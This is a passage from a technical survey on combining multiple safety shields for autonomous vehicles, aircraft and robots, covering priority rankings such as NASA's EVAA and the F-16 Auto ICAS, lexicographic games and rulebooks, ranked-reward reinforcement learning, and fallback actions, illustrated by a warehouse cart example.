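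Engineers can also slow down the switching, but this alone does not restore any guarantee. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, replace strict priorities with a matrix that sets how much each robot yields to each of the others. They prove that the robots do not get stuck if this matrix and the robots' normal controller meet certain conditions. Their filter may relax its constraints slightly, so they enlarge the safety margin to compensate. Some of this relaxation is unavoidable, however heavily the designers penalize it, because the robots' braking is limited.

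### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) uses ranking to control an aircraft. Separate programs called monitors each watch for one danger, such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft or crossing a geofence (a virtual boundary). When the aircraft gets close to a monitor's boundary, that monitor requests a manoeuvre. A module called the Moral Compass then decides which monitor controls the aircraft.

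Mark Skoog, who led the project, explained the mechanism in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Each monitor calculates how serious the consequences would be if it did not get control, using weights from a common set of "rules of behavior". The Moral Compass simply selects the monitor with the highest value:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ c_i(s).$$

According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the project's general order of priority is people, then property, then the mission. EVAA may let an uncrewed aircraft crash to avoid hitting an aircraft with a pilot on board.

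This differs from the run-time rule in two ways. First, the values depend on the situation, so the order can change during a flight, and no property has a permanent guarantee unless the weights always put it first. Second, the switch gives control to one monitor instead of intersecting the allowed sets. Suppose the ground monitor could climb to the left or right, and there is traffic on the right. If it gets control and ignores the traffic, it may turn right even though turning left would avoid both dangers.

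The second version of EVAA may address this. A diagram in Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* includes "non-viable maneuvers by consequence" in the information around the Moral Compass. Such a list would let the software exclude a right turn that the traffic monitor had ruled out.

Choosing the highest value also means that smaller dangers are not added together. If the ground monitor reports a consequence of 10, and two other monitors each report 7 and require the opposite manoeuvre, the ground monitor still gets control.

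Skoog argued that a single program covering every hazard would be as hard to certify as the AI system it was meant to supervise, so the engineers kept the monitors separate. Other designers build separate shields for the same reason. Hook and Skoog add in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex one.

Flight tests of the first version began in May 2017. According to Skoog's presentation, they examined how unintegrated monitors interacted. In one test, the aircraft had to follow waypoints near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and control passed among waypoint following, the geofence monitor and the ground collision monitor.

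The pandemic prevented NASA from completing flight tests of the second version, so the team relied on simulators. NASA reported that the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then being considered for small drones. In rural and wilderness areas, its forced landings were at least as safe as those of human pilots. These results are more about the individual functions than about how the software chose between them. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that EVAA also resolved priority conflicts among simultaneous hazards.

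Skoog has since worked with the company Shield AI on a similar system. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a November 2025 test in which an aircraft with traffic on its right and terrain ahead avoided both by turning left and climbing.

### Ground before air in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force had already combined two such systems in its F-16 fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, takes control at the last moment before an aircraft would hit the ground. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reports that it had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Auto ACAS prevents collisions between aircraft, and the combined system is called Auto ICAS.

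Auto ICAS gives ground avoidance priority over air avoidance, and is also designed to prevent conflicts between the two. In *Integrated Collision Avoidance System Undergoing Phased USAF Testing*, a Lockheed Martin manager told Norris that the designers made the air system "terrain aware", so that it never commands a manoeuvre that would require the ground system to intervene. This corresponds to a lower-priority shield choosing only among actions that the higher-priority shield accepts, as the run-time rule does when the two shields' sets of accepted actions overlap.

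The air system handles conflicts among several aircraft by comparing combinations of manoeuvres. Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, describe the steps:

1. Each aircraft scores the others by distance and closing speed and keeps the three most urgent threats.
2. It selects three of nine possible manoeuvres. Seven are 5g pulls at different bank angles, one pushes the nose down, and one continues the pilot's current manoeuvre.
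3. The aircraft exchange their predicted paths for the next 4.5 seconds.
4. Each one scores every combination using the predicted distances between pairs and selects the best. Four aircraft with three manoeuvres each have $3^4 = 81$ combinations.

If the aircraft reconsidered this choice at every computing step, delays in the data link could leave them following different plans. The software therefore chooses again only periodically and keeps the current manoeuvre until another is clearly better. This also prevents rapid switching like that seen with the water tanks.

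The system also ranks its general aims, placing collision prevention last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Turner and colleagues reason that partial protection that pilots accept is better than full protection they reject. This order limits protection, though. If the predicted paths already overlap instead of just touching, the software requests no manoeuvre, because the aircraft may not have coordinated their choices properly.

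A check of this kind may explain an event from a 2017 test flight that Norris describes in *Inside View*. In one crossing encounter, both aircraft had violated the exclusion zones and the system had activated, but neither aircraft manoeuvred. They were in no danger of actually colliding, because the test pilots kept them at different heights while the software treated them as if they were at the same height.

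In another test, two F-16s flew head-on between two mountains. Both banked right into a 5g climbing turn, and the one carrying Norris passed between a peak and the other aircraft. The test pilot said they were trying to make the system choose between the other aircraft and the ground, and the smart decision was to avoid both.

The Air Force demonstrated Auto ICAS successfully in 2017 but did not put it into service, according to Wetsig, because it lacked a suitable data link. Without one, the aircraft cannot exchange the paths that the joint selection depends on.

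Another F-16 project, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), avoids ranking by combining limits on acceleration, altitude and position into a single safety function. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region, the software blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre that respects all the limits. The software kept the aircraft within these limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The approach needs a backup manoeuvre that satisfies every limit at once, and ranking is for situations where no such manoeuvre exists.

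### Computing the priorities in advance

Research on supervisory control formalized priorities in the 1990s. In ordinary modular control, an event such as starting a machine can happen only if every supervisor with authority over it permits it, much as a combined shield allows only what all its members allow. *Modular Supervisory Control with Priorities for Discrete Event Systems* (Chen, Lafortune and Lin, 1995) gave each supervisor a priority function and used these functions to combine the supervisors' decisions.

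The priorities can differ from event to event, so a supervisor may prevail on one event and yield on another, which a single ranking of shields does not permit. *Design of nonblocking modular supervisors using event priority functions* (2000) uses these priorities to reduce or eliminate the blocking that ordinary modular control can cause. Its motivating example is a telephone system.

*Priority assignment algorithms for resolving blocking in modular control* (Chen et al., 1996) presents algorithms that assign priorities to individually nonblocking supervisors so that their combination is also nonblocking. Some of the algorithms always favour one designated supervisor.

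These algorithms analyse the combined behaviour before the system runs, whereas the run-time rule only compares sets in the current state. But priorities only settle disagreements, and both of the cart's supervisors would let it onto the ramp, so priorities alone can't keep it off. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune later add coordinating filters to the supervisors instead, and show that the resulting control is safe and nonblocking.

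### Who sets the order

An algorithm can find priorities that prevent blocking, but it cannot determine whether an injury is worse than a damaged drone. Industry rules leave that decision open. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a revision of the standard for systems that supervise untrusted aircraft software. The revised standard requires designers who use several monitors to provide a clear priority logic but does not prescribe one, and the paper lists the choice between monitors as a subject for further research.

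Skoog proposes that a regulator, or whoever has authority over the area, supply the weights. The weights could change during a flight, for example when a delivery drone flies from open country into a city with rules on noise and privacy. This makes the priority order public and easy to revise, but each new set of weights can change which monitor gets control, so engineers have to test again.

The right order also depends on the vehicle. In an F-16, hitting the ground usually kills the pilot, and Auto ICAS puts ground avoidance first. For an uncrewed aircraft, Skoog's presentation classifies a ground collision as loss of property and an air collision as loss of life, so air avoidance comes first. Using the F-16's order on a drone would put protecting the drone ahead of protecting people in other aircraft.

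An incorrect order costs nothing until the shields conflict. Suppose a conflict between two shields occurs with probability $p$ per mission, and that giving up their properties costs $L_1$ and $L_2$ on average. Putting the less costly property first then adds an expected loss of

$$p \cdot |L_1 - L_2|.$$

If entering the bay where people work costs 1,000,000 euros on average, entering the wet bay costs 1,000, and the cart reaches the fork once in 10,000 deliveries, the wrong order adds about 100 euros per delivery. Almost all of that loss comes from rare, severe accidents, so thousands of uneventful deliveries are weak evidence that the order is right.

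Even tests with several simultaneous dangers may not reveal the mistake. In both the flight between the mountains and the Shield AI test, one manoeuvre avoided both the aircraft and the terrain, so a system that correctly intersected the allowed sets would have passed with either order. To test the order, engineers need states where no action satisfies every shield. They can find such states with the forward search described earlier and reproduce them in a simulator.

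## Lexicographic preferences over properties

The run-time ranking lets the cart leave the hall because it compares only the actions available at one moment, and in the hall the shields agree. Designers can instead rank whole futures. Write $x_i = 1$ if property $i$ holds throughout a run and $x_i = 0$ if the run breaks it at some point. With the properties numbered from the most important down, outcome $x$ is lexicographically better than outcome $y$ if, for some $k$,

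$$x_1 = y_1, \ \dots, \ x_{k-1} = y_{k-1} \quad \text{and} \quad x_k > y_k.$$

Dictionaries order words the same way, since a later letter matters only if all earlier ones match. A run that satisfies only the top property, $(1,0,0)$, is better than one that satisfies only the other two, $(0,1,1)$. For the cart, every run that enters the ramp satisfies only one of the two properties, giving $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, while waiting in the hall satisfies both, giving $(1,1)$.

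### Solving the games in order

To build a shield that follows this order, designers solve one game per property and pass the remaining actions on to the next game:

1. Compute the winning region for the top property. In each of its states, keep only the actions that the maximally permissive shield allows.
2. In the game that remains, find the states from which the controller can also keep the second property. In those states, keep only the actions that are sure to stay among them. Leave the actions in all other states as they are.
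3. Repeat step 2 for the third property, and so on down the ranking.

Suppose keeping the cart out of the left bay, where people work, ranks first. The first game leaves "turn right" as the only action at the fork. In the second game, turning right leads to the wet floor, so the fork drops out, then the ramp, and the hall keeps only "wait". The reverse order changes a single entry:

| State | People first | Wet floor first |
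|---|---|---|
| Hall | wait | wait |
| Ramp | drive on | drive on |
| Fork | turn right | turn left |

The hall entry is the same in both columns because the cart can keep both properties from there. This holds in general. After step $i$, the states from which the controller can keep the first $i$ properties together retain exactly the actions that are sure to stay among such states. After the last step, these states are the joint winning region $J$, and their actions are those of the joint shield:

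$$\{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq J \,\} \quad \text{for } s \in J.$$

This formula does not depend on the order of the properties. The order matters only outside $J$, for example when a cart starts on the ramp because someone parked it there.

It also matters when $J$ is empty. The third property forbids waiting in the hall for more than a minute, and the cart cannot keep all three properties. If the third property ranks last, the first two games leave only "wait", so the cart stays where it is and obstructs the hall. With the run-time rule, the same ranking sent it to the wet bay. If the third property ranks second, the cart drives up the ramp and turns right, violating the wet-floor property.

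Each game must pass all the allowed actions to the next, since a single plan would leave nothing to choose in the next game. For properties such as never running out of battery, *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) keeps the choices open by labelling each move with the lowest charge at which a robot can safely make it.

The main drawback is that each game adds another property's variables to those of the games before it. If six properties each require a memory of ten states, the first game has ten times as many states as the environment alone, and the sixth has a million times as many. Unless designers can shrink the last game, they may have to stop after the few most important properties and leave the rest to the run-time ranking.

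### Breaking a property as little as possible

A car that crosses a solid line to pass a parked van has broken the lane rule. If the outcome records only whether the rule held, returning to the lane afterwards does not improve it. Designers therefore often measure how badly a run breaks each rule.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, the paper suggests the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes as hard as possible when it cannot avoid a collision. The planner minimizes the numbers lexicographically.

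*Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to a car that cannot reach its destination without breaking some rule of the road. The algorithm finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) handles continuous motion and reports a test in which an autonomous golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and returned to its lane, although cutting across the oncoming lane would have been a shorter route to the goal.

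If each property is either kept or broken, ordinary weights can reproduce the lexicographic order. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives property $i$ of $n$ a reward of $2^{n-i}$. With three properties, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so keeping the top one earns more than keeping the other two together.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues find the best plan by building one graph that contains all the properties and their rewards, and searching it once. Testing every subset of the properties would take up to $2^n$ searches, or 1,024 for ten properties. The single search takes time proportional to $N \log N$ for a graph of size $N$, but $N$ can grow exponentially with the length of the specifications.

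This method assumes that the robot's moves always succeed and that nothing opposes it. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018) adds random outcomes and an intelligent attacker. Finding the best strategy then requires solving a nonlinear optimization problem, so the paper also provides a faster heuristic.

### Rules that nobody has ranked

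A complete ranking forces designers to compare every pair of rules, including pairs that no law or regulator has compared. In the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, one rule may outrank another, two rules may share a rank, or they may be incomparable. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more severely than $y$, there is a higher-ranked rule that $y$ breaks more severely than $x$. If the rulebook ranks all the rules in a single line, this ordering of outcomes is lexicographic.

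Suppose a car meets an obstacle and has four options:

| Option | Stays blocked | Passes too close | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | yes | yes | no |
| Squeeze past within the lane | no | yes | no |
| Cross the line | no | no | yes |
| Cross the line on a longer path | no | no | yes |

The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and a short path last, and leaves clearance and lane keeping incomparable. Stopping is then the worst option, and the shorter crossing is better than the longer one, but the rulebook does not determine whether to squeeze past the obstacle or cross the line. A manufacturer can decide that by ranking one of the two rules higher, and Censi and colleagues prove that adding such a ranking never reverses an existing preference. Adding a new rule below all the existing ones also preserves those preferences.

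A lexicographic ordering can allow a weighted sum for rules of equal rank. The 2023 monograph *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* likewise combines a hierarchy of rules with weights for individual rules, and calls the result a prioritized safety specification.

One of their experiments shows that the ranking can change how a car responds to an unavoidable collision. They presented the planner of a test car with two simulated vehicles that appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not brake in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane, even though the impact there would be faster.

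Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that the most important priorities belong in public regulation. Their company, nuTonomy, used about 15 rules in its own software. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, divided into about a dozen priority groups.

### When violations have probabilities

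Suppose the cart is at the fork and has more information about the two bays. The left bay is usually empty, so turning left endangers a person with probability 0.01, and the floor there is dry. Turning right endangers nobody, but the cart skids with probability 0.9. Not endangering people is the highest-priority property.

Under a strict lexicographic order, the cart turns right because the risk to people is 0 instead of 0.01, and skidding would matter only if the risks were equal. With a tolerance of 0.02, the designers treat any option within 0.02 of the best as equally good on the top property. Both turns meet that condition, so the cart turns left to avoid the skid.

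A weighted sum multiplies each probability by the cost of the violation and picks the lower total:

| Weights (person, skid) | Turn left | Turn right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | left |
| 90 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | either |
| 1,000 and 1 | 10 | 0.9 | right |

The doubling weights that reproduce the strict order when outcomes are certain no longer do so when outcomes are uncertain. For two properties the weights are 2 and 1, which gives a weighted risk of 0.02 for left and 0.9 for right, so the cart turns left. A weight ratio above 90 restores the strict choice here, but if the risk to people were 0.001, the ratio would have to exceed 900. No fixed weights match the strict order for every risk.

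### Games with chance and an opponent

Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, solve the general problem for games in which a controller and an opponent take turns and some moves have random results. Each objective is either to avoid certain states or to reach them. The value of a state is the lexicographically best list of probabilities that the controller can secure:

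$$v(s) = \sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{\rho}\ \big(P^{\pi,\rho}_s(\Omega_1), \dots, P^{\pi,\rho}_s(\Omega_n)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller's strategy, $\rho$ is the opponent's, and $\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_n$ are the objectives in order of importance.

Their algorithm also solves one objective at a time and removes the actions that are not optimal for it. This is enough if all the objectives are safety properties, but not if some require reaching a goal. In one example, the controller can go round a loop or take a gamble that reaches the goal half the time. Going round the loop once does not reduce the chance of success, so the algorithm keeps that action. If the next objective is to avoid a danger, the safest plan is to circle forever and never reach the goal. The algorithm prevents this by requiring play to continue until the controller has reached the goal or lost any chance of doing so.

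The best strategies do not need to randomize, but they need up to $2^n - 1$ memory states to track which of the $n$ objectives have already succeeded or failed. The best strategy can achieve a less important objective first if that objective lies on the way to the most important one.

For a fixed number of objectives, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, the same bound as for a single objective. For an unlimited number, it is PSPACE-hard, and the best known algorithms take nondeterministic exponential time. Games with several unranked objectives are not even known to be decidable.

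In tests, ranking the objectives added little computing time. In the largest model, which had 1.4 million states, an intruder must avoid an observer, leave the area and, if possible, find a precious item. Solving for these three objectives in ranked order took 281 seconds, compared with 172 seconds for solving them separately.

Only the first number in the value is a guarantee by itself, though. Suppose the opponent can choose between two outcomes. In the first, the top property holds with probability one half and the lower one holds for certain. In the second, the top property holds for certain and the lower one fails. The value is $(0.5, 1)$, because the first outcome is lexicographically worse for the controller. But if the opponent is just wind, the second outcome may occur instead, and then the lower property fails despite its value of 1. The procedure for shields without probabilities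 avoids this problem because it never assumes that the environment tries to violate the most important property first.

*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (2025) studies a more general setting, in which an automaton determines which of two plays a player prefers. Such an automaton can express a lexicographic order over several objectives, among other preferences.

### For and against a strict order

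*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives the strict order from assumptions about rational preferences. In standard utility theory, a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single number. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

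Shakerinava and colleagues consider a single unsafe outcome and replace the continuity axiom of expected utility theory with an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They prove that a person whose preferences satisfy the axiom must compare gambles first by their probability of safety, and use the expected value of the safe outcomes only to break ties. No single reward number can represent such preferences.

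The proof shows that a strict order is coherent, but not that anyone should accept Safety First. Few people follow it. For example, most people still go out to restaurants, even though driving there is riskier than eating at home. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off, a situation that may be less common in practice.

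A strict order does have a practical advantage over a fixed limit on risk. If designers require a risk of zero and the cart is already at a fork where every turn is risky, no plan meets the requirement. The lexicographic order still picks the least risky turn, so designers need not know in advance how much safety is achievable. With a limit on risk, the best policy may also have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic problem always has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting state. (The theorem assumes that later steps count for less than earlier ones in every objective, including safety.)

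The most serious objection is that exact ties are rare when outcomes are probabilistic. Almost every action slightly changes the risk to people, so the lower-priority properties may never affect the choice. This happened in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments. In one, a robot had to save a person from a burning building and, as a second objective, avoid damage to itself. The first objective reduced the average number of actions per state from 2.52 to 1.01, so the second could affect almost no choices.

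Rounding makes the problem worse. Their software stops refining each probability when it changes by no more than $10^{-8}$ per round, so a numerical error can decide whether the lower property is considered at all. Measuring violations finely has a similar effect. If a speeding rule counts milliseconds, one less millisecond of speeding justifies any breach of the rules below it.

These objections are much weaker for shields that give absolute guarantees. Each property is either guaranteed or not, so many actions tie on the top property, and the lower-ranked properties can decide among them. A strict order therefore suits such shields better than systems that can only limit the probability of harm.

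### How tolerances can go wrong

A tolerance lets lower-ranked properties influence the choice, but designers have to decide what it covers. If it applies separately at each fork, the cart can turn left every time. After 100 forks with a risk of 0.01 each, the probability that it has endangered someone is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

If the tolerance covers the whole journey, the cart may turn left at two forks, for a total risk of 1.99%, and must then turn right at all the others. The shield therefore needs to remember past risks. Heck and colleagues show that, for limits on total risk in general, whether a shield can safely allow an action may depend on the agent's earlier actions as well as its current state.

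Measuring the tolerance from the best available option can also produce odd choices. Suppose a fork has three exits:

| Exit | Risk to people | Risk of skidding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the cart rules out C, because C's risk to people is 0.03 higher than A's, and then prefers B to A. If someone closes A, the lowest remaining risk is B's, at 0.015. C is now within the tolerance, so the cart switches to C, which is twice as dangerous to people as B. Closing an exit the cart would not have used changes its choice. Neither a strict order nor a weighted sum has this flaw.

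### Learning with ranked rewards

If designers lack an exact model, the agent can learn from experience how its actions affect the ranked objectives. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the agent a separate reward for each objective. In each state, the agent estimates how much of each reward each action will earn in the long run. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then filters those by the second reward, and so on.

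Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite environments if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\tau$ is small enough. Specifically, $\tau$ must be positive but smaller than the difference in true value between any two actions. Designers can't usually know this limit in advance. (Taken literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, which are the cases where the second reward matters. It makes sense if it covers only actions whose values differ.)

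For a larger tolerance, they prove a weaker result. In the long run, the policy's loss on each of the first two rewards is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss can reach 100 times the tolerance, because small concessions add up over many steps, as they do at the cart's forks.

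A second family of algorithms directly adjusts a policy, such as a neural network. The agent learns all the objectives at once, but learns the less important ones more slowly. Improving these must not worsen the more important ones by more than a small tolerance, which shrinks during training.

Some other methods treat an objective as satisfied once it passes a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms for ranked tasks were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which ordinary algorithms use to calculate a state's value from the values of its successors, does not apply. Some of these algorithms could also fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and an alternative that adjusts the policy directly.

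Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms eventually learn a safe policy but do not guarantee safety during training, and trying every action infinitely often includes trying those that cause crashes. If a crash is unacceptable, designers still need a shield for the highest-priority properties from the first training step, and can use ranked rewards for the lower-priority objectives.

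## Fallback actions

A fallback is an action or short policy, such as braking to a halt, that designers fix in advance. The software executes it when it rejects the agent's proposal or when the shields have no allowed action in common. Designers use a fallback in the hope of preserving every property, rather than choosing which one to give up, as they would with a ranking or lexicographic order.

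A fallback is sound in a state if following it from there keeps every property forever, whatever the environment does. Write $\beta(s)$ for the action the fallback takes in state $s$, and $K$ for the set of states where it is sound:

$$K = \{\, s : \text{every run that follows } \beta \text{ from } s \text{ keeps all the properties forever} \,\}.$$

Suppose the cart's fallback is to wait. Waiting satisfies both properties in the hall, but the shields agree there, so the software never uses the fallback. The shields first disagree at the fork, where the cart cannot wait. It could not have waited on the ramp either. Any turn the designers choose as the fallback for the fork violates one of the properties.

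The same problem arises whenever the shields are maximally permissive. Such shields disagree only outside the joint winning region $J$. No fallback is sound there, because a sound fallback would satisfy all the properties together, which is impossible outside $J$. Calling a fallback when shields disagree therefore helps only with spurious conflicts. For example, if the fork has a third exit into the yard and two restrictive shields each allow only one turn, driving straight on is a sound fallback.

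### Testing every action against the fallback

The software therefore has to consider the fallback before the shields disagree. In the sound version, it tests every action the agent proposes:

1. If all possible successors of the proposed action lie in $K$, it executes the action.
2. Otherwise, it executes $\beta(s)$.

An agent that starts in $K$ never leaves it. If the proposed action passes the test, the next state is in $K$. If it fails, the agent follows the fallback for one step. Because the fallback satisfies all the properties when started from the current state, it also satisfies them when continued from any possible successor, so the next state is again in $K$. Every state in $K$ is safe for all the properties, so the agent violates none of them.

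The set $K$ lies inside $J$, because the fallback is a controller that enforces all the properties at once from every state of $K$. The agent therefore never enters a doomed state. It also never reaches a blocking state of the maximally permissive shields, since those shields all allow $\beta(s)$ at every state $s$ in $K$.

For the cart, $K$ contains only the hall. Entering the ramp fails the test, so the cart waits.

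Finding $K$ takes less work than solving the joint game, because the algorithm tests one action per state instead of all of them. With $F_i$ for the safe states of property $i$, it computes

$$K_0 = F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_n, \qquad K_{j+1} = \{\, s \in K_j : T(s,\beta(s)) \subseteq K_j \,\}$$

until a round removes nothing.

### What a poor fallback costs

With a poor fallback, the agent stays safe but may be unable to do much. In the example where the fork has an exit into the yard, suppose the fallback is to wait when in the hall, drive on when on the ramp, and turn right when at the fork. Turning right leads to the wet floor, so neither the fork nor the ramp is in $K$. The cart can then never leave the hall, although a joint shield would let it drive to the yard.

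If the fallback instead goes straight at the fork, $K$ contains the hall, the ramp, the fork and the yard. This is all of $J$, so the test forbids nothing unnecessarily.

Designers can also supply several fallbacks, each with its own set. The software accepts an action if every possible successor lies in at least one of these sets. If it later has to reject a proposal, it uses a fallback that is sound in the current state. Adding fallbacks never shrinks the permitted region, and may enlarge it a lot if one fallback works in the hall and another in the yard.

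### Factored shields with a default action

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a fallback to resolve conflicts between shields that cover different parts of a map. On their grid maps, each shield monitors whichever agents are inside a three-by-three block of cells.

Consider a corridor of six cells. One shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the other covers cells 4 to 6. A blue agent is staying in cell 3, and an orange agent in cell 4 wants to move left. The software proceeds as follows:

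1. It translates the orange agent's move into a "leave" request to the right-hand shield and a "join" request to the left-hand shield.
2. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its own block. The right-hand shield accepts the "leave" request, but the left-hand shield refuses the "join" request because cell 3 is occupied.
3. A crossing needs both shields' approval, so the orange agent executes the default action, "stay".

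Staying is safe only if no other agent moves into cell 4. Suppose a third agent in cell 5 tries to follow the orange one. If the right-hand shield assumed that the orange agent would leave, it would let the third agent into cell 4, and the two would collide.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore build each shield for the case where the neighbouring shield blocks the crossing. In the safety game, an agent that requests to leave may still be in its cell at the next step, so the third agent has to wait until the orange one has left. This requirement makes "stay" a sound fallback wherever the software might use it. It also slows traffic, because agents cannot follow each other across a border without a gap.

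In early tests, two agents learned to cross four small maps. Each figure is an average over ten training runs:

| Map | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.03 | 7.31 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 28.38 | 29.96 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 11.97 | 14.02 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

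Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions, while the same learning algorithm without a shield had collisions on every map. The factored shields added at most about two steps. On the MIT map the reward fell by 36 points, which 1.6 extra steps cannot explain. Collisions with walls, which each carry a 10-point penalty, may account for part of the drop.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested factored shields on two tasks with four agents, too many for their central shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, the shielded agents had no collisions. Unshielded agents had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other, though they also earned more reward there.

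### When stopping is unsafe

"Stay" works as a fallback on a grid because the agent keeps its cell. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) also uses a simulated environment in which actions control acceleration, so an agent that chooses "stay" continues at its current speed. The paper adds a separate "brake" action for this environment, and a faster agent needs more distance to brake.

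Braking can also create a new danger. A car that stops on a motorway avoids the obstacle ahead but may be hit by the car behind. Braking is a sound fallback here only if the designers can assume that the car behind keeps a safe distance, as in the column of cars.

Another property may rule out stopping altogether. A drone can avoid every building by hovering, but it can't hover indefinitely if a second property requires it to land before its battery runs out. A team that tests its fallback only against its own property would miss this conflict.

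Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. In *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019) simulate aircraft that fly at 15 metres per second or faster and turn by at most 13° a second. Even at the lowest speed, their tightest circle has a radius of about 66 metres. One suitable fallback is for all the aircraft to circle at the same turn rate.

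Squires and colleagues build a barrier function for each pair from such a manoeuvre. Let $\rho$ be a function that is negative when the two aircraft are too close, and let $s_\beta(t)$ be the state after they have followed the manoeuvre from $s$ for time $t$. The barrier function is

$$h(s) = \inf_{t \ge 0}\ \rho(s_\beta(t)).$$

The value $h(s)$ is at least zero exactly when the two aircraft could begin the manoeuvre now and never come too close to each other. The set where $h(s) \ge 0$ therefore corresponds to $K$ for that pair.

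These functions can still conflict if they use different manoeuvres, much as the pairwise results conflicted for the three air taxis. Squires and colleagues give positions where one constraint requires an aircraft to turn right as sharply as possible and another requires it to turn left.

One solution is to build all the functions from one shared manoeuvre. In any state that every function classifies as safe, this manoeuvre satisfies all the constraints, so they have a common solution. The manoeuvre can have one aircraft turn left while another flies straight, as long as every function assumes the same behaviour for a given aircraft.

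### Building separate shields around one fallback

The idea also works for shields on finite graphs. Suppose several teams agree on a fallback $\beta$ and each builds a shield for its own property:

$$K_i = \{\, s : \text{following } \beta \text{ from } s \text{ keeps property } i \text{ forever} \,\}, \qquad \sigma_i(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq K_i \,\}.$$

If a state $s$ is in every set $K_i$, every shield allows $\beta(s)$, so $s$ is not blocking. Any action that all the shields allow in $s$ leads only to states that are also in every $K_i$. An agent that starts in such a state therefore never gets stuck, and the teams do not need to know each other's properties.

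In the original fork example, suppose the teams agree on a fallback in which the cart waits if it is in the hall, drives on if it is on the ramp, and turns right if it is at the fork. The team that protects the wet bay finds that this fallback fails on the ramp, so its shield bars the cart from entering it. This prevents the conflict even though the team knows nothing about the people in the left bay.

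The choice of fallback affects which states the agents can start in. Squires and colleagues placed 20 simulated aircraft in a circle, each with its goal on the opposite side. The aircraft could start pointing straight at the centre when their shared fallback was circling, but they had to point 25° away from it when the fallback was straight flight, because otherwise they would have started outside the safe set.

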